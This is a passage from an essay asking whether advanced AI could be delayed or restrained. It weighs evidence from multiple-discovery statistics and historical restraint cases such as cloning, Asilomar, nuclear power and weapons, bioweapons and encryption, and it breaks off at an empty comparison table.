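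### Momentum and the dilemma of control

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power systems, argued that the balance of influence between society and a technology shifts as the technology ages. A young system is open to influence because few people depend on it. As it grows, it acquires specialised machines, as well as trained staff, investors, regulators and customers who have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes called this technological momentum. In one of his examples, German chemists and engineers learned during the First World War to make nitrogen compounds at very high pressure on a huge scale. After the war, their company looked for other uses for the plant and the skills, and moved on to synthetic methanol and then to petrol from coal.

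Hughes meant momentum as an alternative to both determinism and social construction. He thought mature systems could still change direction, but that turning them took a greater force, such as a war, an oil crisis or a determined government. His account therefore weakens the claims that a young technology will arrive early and take a fixed form, but gives some support to the claim that an old one is irreversible. For AI, it favours acting before data centres, careers and public services depend on a particular kind of system.

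David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the trouble with that advice in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg sees the same problem in the history of bans, where those with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

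The two ways out of the dilemma are to learn about a technology's effects sooner or to make later changes easier. Collingridge favoured the second. He recommended decisions that people can easily correct, and technologies that do not commit society to one course before anyone understands it. For AI this would mean keeping alternatives in use and avoiding dependence on one supplier or design, which is worth doing even without knowing which dangers will turn out to be real. However, a system that is easy to abandon often lacks some of the efficiency that makes large, integrated ones attractive, and a state or company in close competition may be unwilling to accept that loss.

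AI fits the dilemma imperfectly, because people were arguing about the dangers of superhuman machines decades before anyone could build one. The main obstacle is disagreement about how likely the dangers are and what form they will take, rather than ignorance that they are possible. In the two-state example, a disagreement of that kind was enough to break a halt.

According to Sandberg, bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. He adds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, because most researchers and firms want to stay within the law, and that none of the bans he examined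 was completely effective. This is a serious problem if a technology would be disastrous even if it appeared only once, but much less of one if the aim is to postpone it or keep it rare.

He himself prefers differential technology development, a strategy close to Buterin's d/acc that changes the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce risk come earlier. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks earlier vaccines would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Drago makes the same point about weapons, writing that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Both dispute the Mechanize claim that the order of inventions is roughly fixed. That claim holds for lenses and telescopes, because a telescope needs a lens, but they have the stronger argument for technologies that do not depend on each other, such as telescopes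 and vaccines.

Reordering also requires less cooperation than a ban, because one country or one wealthy donor can pay for a vaccine without anyone else's consent. But someone still has to judge in advance which technologies are protective. This is easy for vaccines but harder for AI, because a method that makes a system more reliable may also make it more useful, and so give people another reason to build it.

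## How often inventions are made independently

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. When two people independently make the same invention, removing one of them should change its date very little. Scholars call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. They are the usual evidence for early arrival, and Barnett and colleagues rely on them.

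Multiples are better evidence of what happens when one inventor drops out than of what happens under a ban. Suppose ten teams each have a 10 percent chance of building a device this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If one team disbands, that chance falls only to 61 percent, but if a law cuts every team's chance to 1 percent, it falls to just under 10 percent. The teams are independent in that none copies another, but they live under similar laws and want the same prizes, so a change in those conditions affects them all. Multiples are therefore mostly evidence about P₀, the chance of arrival when nobody resists. They bear on P₁ only indirectly, because prevention has to reach more people when more people could succeed.

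### Lists without a denominator

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took their cases from histories of science and technology, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Kelly (2010) notes in *Convergence* that the independent liquefactions of oxygen came within about a month of each other, but other cases on the list are decades or centuries apart. The list matches Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked on hydrostatics about eighteen centuries later, and Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which it dates to 1865, with that of three botanists who reached the same results in 1900.

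A long gap between independent discoveries is evidence that the discovery would eventually have been made, but also that it might not have been made early. Mendel's results were within reach, and even in print, for decades before biologists used them. Critics also said the list was vague about when two discoveries are the same, as the management scholar Michaël Bikard recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

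By 1961 Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, had 261 examples and drew a bolder conclusion. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his proposal that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to have only one discoverer. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton was right that a single discoverer doesn't show that nobody else could have succeeded, since publication gives others a reason to stop. But lists of discoverers cannot test his theory if the lack of a second discoverer never counts against it.

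Merton made a more careful claim two years later in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that nobody knows how many investigators it takes to make a solution likely, because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Merton was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by cutting duplicate research, and he warned that if funders keep reducing the number of investigators, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for a time. The same reasoning suggests that someone who wanted to delay a discovery could try to reduce the number of people working on it.

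Neither list can show how common multiples are, because its compilers looked only for multiples. A list of 261 people struck by lightning could be accurate, but it wouldn't show how likely a person is to be struck. Recent scholarship still makes this error. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. A survey can show that only if researchers chose the technologies before they knew how many inventors each one had.

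### Counts that have one

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, makes the same objection to the lists and then reviews several attempts to improve on them. Hagstrom (1974) asked scientists about their experience. Hill and Stein (2020) used an archive of protein structures, Painter and colleagues (2020) tracked new words in evolutionary medicine, Bikard (2020) looked for twin papers, and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected patent disputes. The table gives their results as Clancy reports them.

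| Study | What counts as a multiple | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports that someone has already anticipated their current project | 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966 | 1.2% |
| Hill and Stein | Two or more teams independently work out the structure of closely related proteins | Nearly all protein structures from 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
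| Painter and colleagues | Two or more papers introduce the same new technical term in the same year | 3,488 new terms from 2007 to 2011 that later papers also used | 5.6% (197 terms) |
| Bikard | Later papers repeatedly cite two papers side by side | 29.3 million biomedical papers | Under 0.04% (10,927 pairs) |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | The US patent office has to decide who invented something first | 6.3 million successful patent applications | 0.02% (1,329 decisions) |

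Hagstrom's figure covers only the part of each project that the scientist had finished. If respondents were on average halfway through, the chance of losing a race over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. Hagstrom also found that 63 percent of respondents had lost a race at least once in their careers. The two results are consistent, since a scientist who runs a 2.5 percent risk on each of forty projects has a 64 percent chance of losing at least once.

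The protein count is the most trustworthy of the five. Structural biologists deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and the deposit usually stays confidential until then, so the archive includes work by teams that finished and then learned that someone else had published first. Painter and colleagues had no such record, and some of their 197 terms may come from one author who used the same new word in two papers. Clancy guesses that the true rate is closer to 2 or 3 percent. Also, two people who borrow the same word from another field have not necessarily made the same discovery.

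The two lowest figures are probably far too low. Bikard's program can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full text. His rate would match the 3 percent found elsewhere if only about one paper in eighty met those conditions. Until 2013, the United States gave patent rights to whoever had invented first, so officials opened a proceeding when two applicants claimed substantially the same thing. These proceedings missed any inventor who heard about a rival and gave up before applying.

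Clancy therefore uses another method for patents, based on the reasons examiners give for rejecting applications. Examiners later cited about 14 percent of a sample of 1.4 million patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. He estimates that at most 57 percent of these rejections ended the application, and multiplying the two percentages gives about 8 percent of patents reinvented over a decade. He puts little weight on this number because it leaves out inventors who stopped after searching the records and includes people who knew of the original patent and tried to get a close copy past the examiner.

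### How long a lost idea stays lost

The rate at which scientists lose races can be turned into an estimate of how long the world would wait if the winner had never started. Clancy assumes that a project takes one year and that somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea in that time. If the first scientist drops the idea and the yearly chance p stays the same, the probability that nobody publishes it within n years is

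$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years is 67 percent for p = 0.02 and 54 percent for p = 0.03. The median waits are about 34 and 23 years, respectively. If the project takes two years and the same risk is spread over both, the chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 percent. Early arrival therefore looks false for a typical piece of research, since one person's decision not to pursue an idea could delay it by a generation.

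Clancy has two reservations about this result. One is that the yearly chance may change. As neighbouring questions get answered, a gap may become easier to notice, or the field may move on so that nobody looks there again. The direction of the change matters a lot, as it did for the forbidden technology in the discussion of Bostrom's conjecture. If the chance starts at a hypothetical 2 percent and grows by a tenth of its value each year, the probability that the idea is still missing after 20 years is 30 percent. If it shrinks at that rate, the probability is 84 percent.

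His other reservation, which matters more for advanced AI, is that the calculation treats all ideas alike, although more researchers work on the promising ones. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before anyone started work on it. Proteins with higher estimates drew more teams, and the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures that several teams solved collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, and other researchers found that patent examiners cite valuable patents more often than other patents when they reject later applications.

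If the yearly chance of someone finding an important idea were 10 percent, the probability that nobody found it in 20 years would drop to 12 percent, and the median wait would be under seven years. Clancy chose the 10 percent for illustration, and none of these studies measured it, but the evidence that important ideas have a higher chance of being found is good. He compares knowledge to a tree that, if regrown, would have much the same trunk but different branches and twigs. He thinks ideas are at risk of going undiscovered when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them beforehand.

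### Major inventions

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology on his site Construction Physics, examined the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found some kind of independent second effort for 105 of them, or 55 percent. For 72, or 38 percent of the total, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

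The larger figure includes unsuccessful efforts and even mere descriptions, as long as the mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, although almost certainly nobody could have built one with the materials of the time. His patent came to light when Bell Labs went to patent its transistor in 1948. Potter counts it because he wants to know whether somebody else would have had the idea. The 38 percent figure is more informative about early arrival, because describing a device that nobody can build does not bring it any closer.

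Potter tried to exclude copies. He did not count Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, because Hancock apparently began by analysing a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Many other cases required judgment, and when historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted that. His rates hardly differ between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and he sees no clear change over the 170 years, though successful multiples may have become somewhat rarer in the twentieth century.

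The 38 percent rate is far above the 2.9 percent for protein structures. Potter thinks this is partly because important problems attract more inventors, which agrees with the evidence on citations. His method probably also explains part of the difference, because the criteria he describes set no limit on the time between two efforts, whereas a scientist who loses a race usually loses it within the few years a project takes. His examples include electric telegraphs from 1804 onwards as forerunners of the one Samuel Morse began in 1832. Historians also search harder for forgotten rivals of famous inventions than of obscure ones.

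Even so, Potter found no second success or near-success for about three in five major inventions, which contradicts Lemley's "almost all". In some of these cases, potential inventors stopped when they heard that someone else had succeeded, but nobody can say how many such cases there were.

Another way to test early arrival is to ask how soon inventions were made after they became possible. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that Potter has since used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to examine whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and that most could not. The post gives randomised clinical trials as one idea that could have come much sooner, but describes such cases as rare and notes that closer study often turns up a missing prerequisite.

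This finding supports early arrival more directly than a count of multiples does, because it concerns the delay itself. But it is hard to decide what counts as a prerequisite. The aeroplane physically required a light engine. If a historian also counts public demand, willing investors and a tolerant government as prerequisites, every invention will appear to have arrived as soon as it could, and the finding is no longer evidence about whether people could have withheld them.

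### Multiples by chance

Multiples would turn up even if discovery were a lottery. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The chance that a particular man misses a particular apple is 0.999, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37 percent. When many people each have a small chance of success, the number who succeed follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the probability that exactly k hands land on a given apple is

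$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

With μ = 1, about 37 percent of the apples get no hand, another 37 percent get one, and 26 percent get two or more.

A historian sees only the apples that somebody picked. Among those, 42 percent have more than one hand on them, which could easily look like proof that someone was bound to pick each of them. Yet more than a third of the crop is still on the tree. In general, the share of multiples among the discoveries that people actually make is

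$$1-\frac{\mu}{e^{\mu}-1}$$

Potter's 38 percent corresponds to a mean of about 0.9. If the model were true, about 41 percent of the major inventions possible between 1800 and 1970 would have gone unmade. A high rate of multiples is therefore compatible with chance having decided much of what people invented.

The 41 percent is too uncertain to use as an estimate. In 1986 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton ran six computer simulations that started from the same chance mechanism, and added complications such as scientists hearing about each other's successes and failures, or problems differing in difficulty. The simulations all produced the same pattern of doubles, triples and larger multiples, but different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody made. So the record of multiples is consistent with several answers to the question that matters most for inevitability, which is how many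 possible discoveries are never made.

The lottery is also consistent with inevitability. At a mean of 5 successes, the chance that nobody succeeds is less than 1 percent, so the invention is close to certain even if every step depends on luck. As Merton said, the outcome depends on how many people try and how good their chances are. Both can change. If the mean is 3 and half the effort disappears, the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 5 to 22 percent. At a mean of 5, the same cut raises it only from under 1 percent to 8 percent, so modest restraint does little to prevent an invention that a great many capable people are pursuing.

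### Separated scientific communities

Once people know about a discovery, they rarely make it again. Gunpowder and the compass each seem to have been invented once and then copied, so they offer no evidence about whether the copiers would have invented them independently. Wars and closed borders sometimes allow a better comparison, because they keep one group of scientists from hearing about another's work.

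Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of how the First World War divided scientists. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. The three economists also translated paper titles into English and measured how similar each was to its five closest matches from each side. Before 1914, American papers resembled those from Germany and its allies about as much as they resembled other American papers. From then until the end of the war, papers from the two sides became less similar every year. The gap stopped growing when journals began to circulate again, but it did not fully close.

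Two communities that shared the same knowledge in 1914 then moved in different directions, which would not be expected if inventions simply followed from the state of knowledge. But this evidence covers only four years and relies on titles, which show a paper's topic but not its findings. The war probably also gave each side different problems to solve. German chemists who needed substitutes for blockaded imports would have changed topics even if every journal had arrived on time.

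The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), whose work Clancy also reviews, studied American mathematics before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in probability from the 1930s onwards, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened a new field of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. After contact resumed, they began to cite Soviet papers far more often. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

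These examples show that a large, well-funded community can miss valuable ideas for decades, but not that it missed the most important ones. Clancy notes that the flood of Soviet results had no obvious dramatic effect on American mathematics as a whole, since the number of papers and the citations to them changed little. The major results may have already reached the United States, or Americans may have found them independently. He suggests counting how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that did not circulate abroad had an American counterpart. This would directly test whether important discoveries are more robust than ordinary ones, but he does not know of anyone who has done it.

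### Which inventions are likely to come early

When nobody resists, an invention is likely to come soon after it becomes possible if people can recognise its value beforehand and many of them have the means to try. For example, steel rusted and miners' lamps set off explosions, and everyone in those trades knew what a solution would be worth. Potter quotes an account in which seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently. The evidence for early arrival is much weaker where the value becomes clear only later, where few people have the skills or equipment, or where the discovery begins with an accident. Lemley writes that inventions with a single inventor often come from an accident or an experimental error. Many inventions fall between these two groups because some people saw their value and others doubted it. The counts are too coarse to estimate how long the world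 would have waited for those.

Independent invention is weaker evidence that a technology must take a particular form than that it will arrive early. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons invented steam turbines within two years of each other, but their turbines were of different types. Bostrom's conjecture about capabilities would predict this, since it leaves open which design people end up using. Knowing how many people invented something also doesn't help determine whether people could give it up.

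Advanced AI resembles stainless steel in that the people able to build it already believe it would be enormously valuable. Losing a single founder or laboratory would therefore probably delay it only a little, if several others had the means to continue. The delay could be far longer if governments stopped all of them, but estimating how long requires looking at attempts to hold back a whole field.

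## Historical cases of technologies that were restrained, and of restraint that failed

People have often tried to hold back whole fields of technology, and Grace argues that they have often succeeded. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs and human cloning. She guesses that each has substantial economic value, and that people pursue it far more slowly than they could because they worry about safety or ethics. One of her medical examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. If she is right, people fairly often exercise restraint, meaning they deliberately choose not to develop or use a feasible technology that has some value.

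Grace also cites penicillin, a drug that nobody resisted, as evidence that economic forces are weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. The example is a little unfair, since penicillin was unstable and the chemists who first tried to purify it failed. But no company or government thought the drug worth a larger effort, so its huge potential benefit was not enough to bring it quickly. This weakens the claim that technologies arrive early, even for those that everyone would welcome.

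She adds that restraint rarely needs a treaty. Many people find Victorian clothes handsome, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would look odd. Countries have also left human cloning almost alone without any explicit agreement. This is a fair point about how norms work, but the clothing example involves no prospect of making a fortune. We need cases where the temptation was large to learn how much a norm can withstand.

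### How two projects chose their cases

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has looked for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects situations in which somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harms that would not directly affect them. The definition is narrow because a company that drops a product for fear of bankruptcy is only looking after itself, so its restraint doesn't show whether ethics can overcome self-interest. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to study.

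Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of geoengineering at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. It estimates the value of challenge trials for covid vaccines at a similar sum, plus 100,000 to a million lives. It also lists cases that nobody at AI Impacts has investigated, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

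These sums are enormous, but it is unclear who would have received them, and a benefit spread over the whole world may not tempt any particular person or company. A vaccine maker that finished two months sooner would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more money. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

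Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, many of which still need analysis. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For example, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.

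Many of Maas's cases are not restraint in the sense used here. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, which is evidence that technologies don't always arrive as soon as they are possible, but not that people can refuse them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars and their appeal for touring, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and soon ran flat. Maas says that in some cases the builders thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, that in others officials were fighting each other, and that real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure decided the matter in only "a few".

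Maas thinks his survey probably undercounts restraint, because people forget weapons that were planned but never built. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the host compares this to a bookshelf, where a new book is easier to notice than a missing one. The bias is real, but abandoned projects also tend to look more promising on paper than they would have proved in practice, so counting every one as a technology forgone would overstate restraint.

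### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They announced it the following year, and many governments soon moved to ban human cloning. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by much the same method, so cloning a human is probably feasible, but nobody has credibly shown that they have done it. The restraint has lasted about 29 years without a global ban, supported by differing national laws and widespread disgust.

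Cloning has little appeal, though. It would give most parents little that ordinary fertility treatment does not, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A doctor would have to risk many miscarriages and damaged children for something few people want. Barnett and colleagues treat cloning as the one genuine exception to their rule, but it may be a weak test of that rule.

Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit, is more valuable. It might let couples who carry serious genetic diseases have healthy children. Most of them can already do so by screening embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so the need is greatest among the few who have no unaffected embryos. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports a survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned heritable editing by law and four, including China, banned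 it only in guidelines, which are easier to amend and harder to enforce.

Restraint failed in China, where the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became living babies, in the hope of protecting them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and he went to prison for three years, but scientists disagreed about whether to pursue the technology. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of an international summit that year called the risks too great for trials but said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. Other prominent scientists called for a moratorium instead.

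The pressure has since grown. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin's scientists were testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos that September. Making a baby this way remains illegal in the United States, where Congress has since 2015 stopped the FDA from considering a trial, but companies can still work towards the technology.

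This case fits Bostrom's expectation that neglected technologies get easier with time. Each improvement in safety removes one of the main reasons for the ban. Restraint has prevented early and widespread use, but it depends partly on technical problems that people are trying to solve.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments. Grace said on the podcast Hear This Idea that researchers kept to the pause although many of them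 opposed it.

The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They sorted experiments by risk, matched each class to precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and kept some experiments off limits. Even the milder rules were an improvement, since scientists still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by altered bacteria.

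The pause lasted about seven months, and its organisers never meant to give up the technology. Asilomar therefore supports the view that people can change how a technology develops, but provides little evidence about whether they can prevent its arrival. The pause also benefited from conditions that are hard to reproduce. The scientists who could do the work mostly knew each other, they depended on a few public funders, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Asilomar fits Grace's guess that it is easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to get "piles of money next year".

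### Nuclear power

The downsides of restraint are best documented for nuclear power. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes how countries that faced much the same physics and prices made very different choices about it. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, under a plan the government announced without a parliamentary debate, and its reactors now supply about 70 percent of its electricity. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 percent of voters rejected them in a referendum shortly after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

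Fukushima also led Angela Merkel's government to phase out Germany's nuclear plants, and the last three shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing about half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year. Germany accepted these losses for a benefit that most of its economists would have called small, which is evidence that voters can overrule economic incentives.

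American regulators tightened nuclear safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, though the United States never decided to abandon nuclear power. They had little reason to be lenient, since people blame regulators for an accident but don't credit them for cheap electricity. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two units in Georgia, nobody has completed an American reactor begun after 1978.

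How much money America gave up is uncertain. Heninger supposes that, under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost 20 dollars per megawatt-hour less than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so replacing a fifth of that would save

$$0.2 \times 4\ \text{billion} \times \$20 = \$16\ \text{billion a year}$$

or about 4 percent of what Americans pay for electricity. But he estimates that nuclear power would cost about the same as natural gas, and gas has already replaced much of the coal. Most of the remaining benefit is cleaner air and a more stable climate, for which no power company can charge.

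Restraint can also reinforce itself by keeping a technology expensive. Until construction slowed around 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. If that cut were 20 percent, for example, an industry that doubled five times would pay a third of the original price, while one that doubled only once would still pay 80 percent. When people build less, they learn less about how to lower costs, so they are less tempted to build more. Bostrom's reasoning about neglected technologies leaves out this effect, which helps explain why restraint can last for decades, at least where progress depends on building the technology many times.

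The retreat from nuclear power was not worldwide. China and India are building reactors, and some of the countries that gave up nuclear power are reconsidering. In 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law, and Italy's cabinet approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again. The case is evidence against the claim that a technology's form is fixed, since politics decided how far each country used nuclear power, but not against the claim that the technology would eventually arrive.

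### Nuclear weapons

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, six years after physicists understood nuclear fission. During those years, Leo Szilard persuaded American physicists to withhold results that might help Germany, though a French team refused and published. Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, and he also urged the American government to look into building one. No government tried to stop the bomb from being invented.

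In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would hand nuclear technology to an international authority and eventually give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union refused because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars have interpreted this episode. Some stress that leaders seriously considered radical proposals for a short time after the war. Others conclude that a plan that locks in one country's lead will never look fair to its rivals. Both readings are plausible, and together they suggest that the best time to agree on limits is before anyone is clearly ahead.

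The bomb then spread far more slowly than people feared. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Verfassungsblog estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states have built their own bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. If each programme belonged to a different state, 68 to 74 percent of these states stopped before building a bomb.

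Several mechanisms helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire the bomb and accepted inspections. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored weapons of their own. Enriching uranium also takes large plants that are hard to hide, although Iraq concealed much of its programme until 1991.

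Barnett and his co-founders argue that a weapon like the nuclear bomb is irresistible. They are right about the first bomb but much less right about its spread, because dozens of countries could have built one and did not. They could answer that an American guarantee substitutes for a bomb, so their rule still holds. But diplomats created that substitute on purpose, and if an alliance can make an irresistible weapon optional, the rule leaves more room for choice than they allow.

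### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme. His advisers doubted that such weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons. In 1972 governments opened for signature the Biological Weapons Convention, which was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons but contained no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.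 AI Impacts considers this the best example of a government secretly doing what most people think is wrong.

Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he too left for the West, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also cheating. The two-state example in the discussion of racing would predict this failure, and the convention provided no way to correct the mistake.

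The biological weapons treaty still achieved something. Most countries have no known programme, and no state openly claims the right to have one, though the US government has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping theirs. States seem to have complied most when they saw little use for biological weapons, and the country that most wanted them seems to have complied least.

### The failures that Mechanize cites, and a current warning

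Barnett and colleagues give three further examples of failed restraint. The oldest is printing, which Catholic monarchies tried to control through licences and censorship in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. These controls failed to stop Protestantism, but the monarchies used presses themselves and were not trying to stop printing. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims did not print books in Turkish until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had banned such printing or readers preferred manuscripts.

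Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of the workers who understood them. Samuel Slater, a mill manager, left anyway in 1789 after memorizing the designs, and the next year he had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island. The mill used a machine that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769, so the United States got it about two decades after Britain, though the laws were surely only part of the reason for the delay.

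Encryption is the case closest to software today. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for secure phone calls to which officials would hold a spare key. Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Barnett and his co-founders write that the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him. The government abandoned the chip by 1996 and most of the export rules in 2000. To comply with the export rules, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreigners, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit it.

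In all three cases, a government was trying to limit who could have an existing technology or what they did with it. The cases are good evidence that a useful technology is hard to confine once people know how it works. Because nobody was trying to prevent the invention, though, they are poor evidence about whether the technology had to arrive as early as it did.

Mirror bacteria are a current example of a technology that scientists are trying to restrain before it exists. Most molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a bacterium built from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had earlier worked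 towards such cells themselves. They thought the bacteria were at least a decade away, so researchers have given up almost nothing so far by holding back. Chemists can also make useful mirror-image molecules without a living cell. Restraint should therefore be easy here, and its failure would be a bad sign for harder cases.

### The cases side by side

The table rates each technology by what informed people expected of it at the time, because rating it by what happened later would invite Drago's charge of circularity. The ratings are rough, and several are open to dispute.

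| Case | Substitutes | Expected advantage | Capable actors | Detection | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
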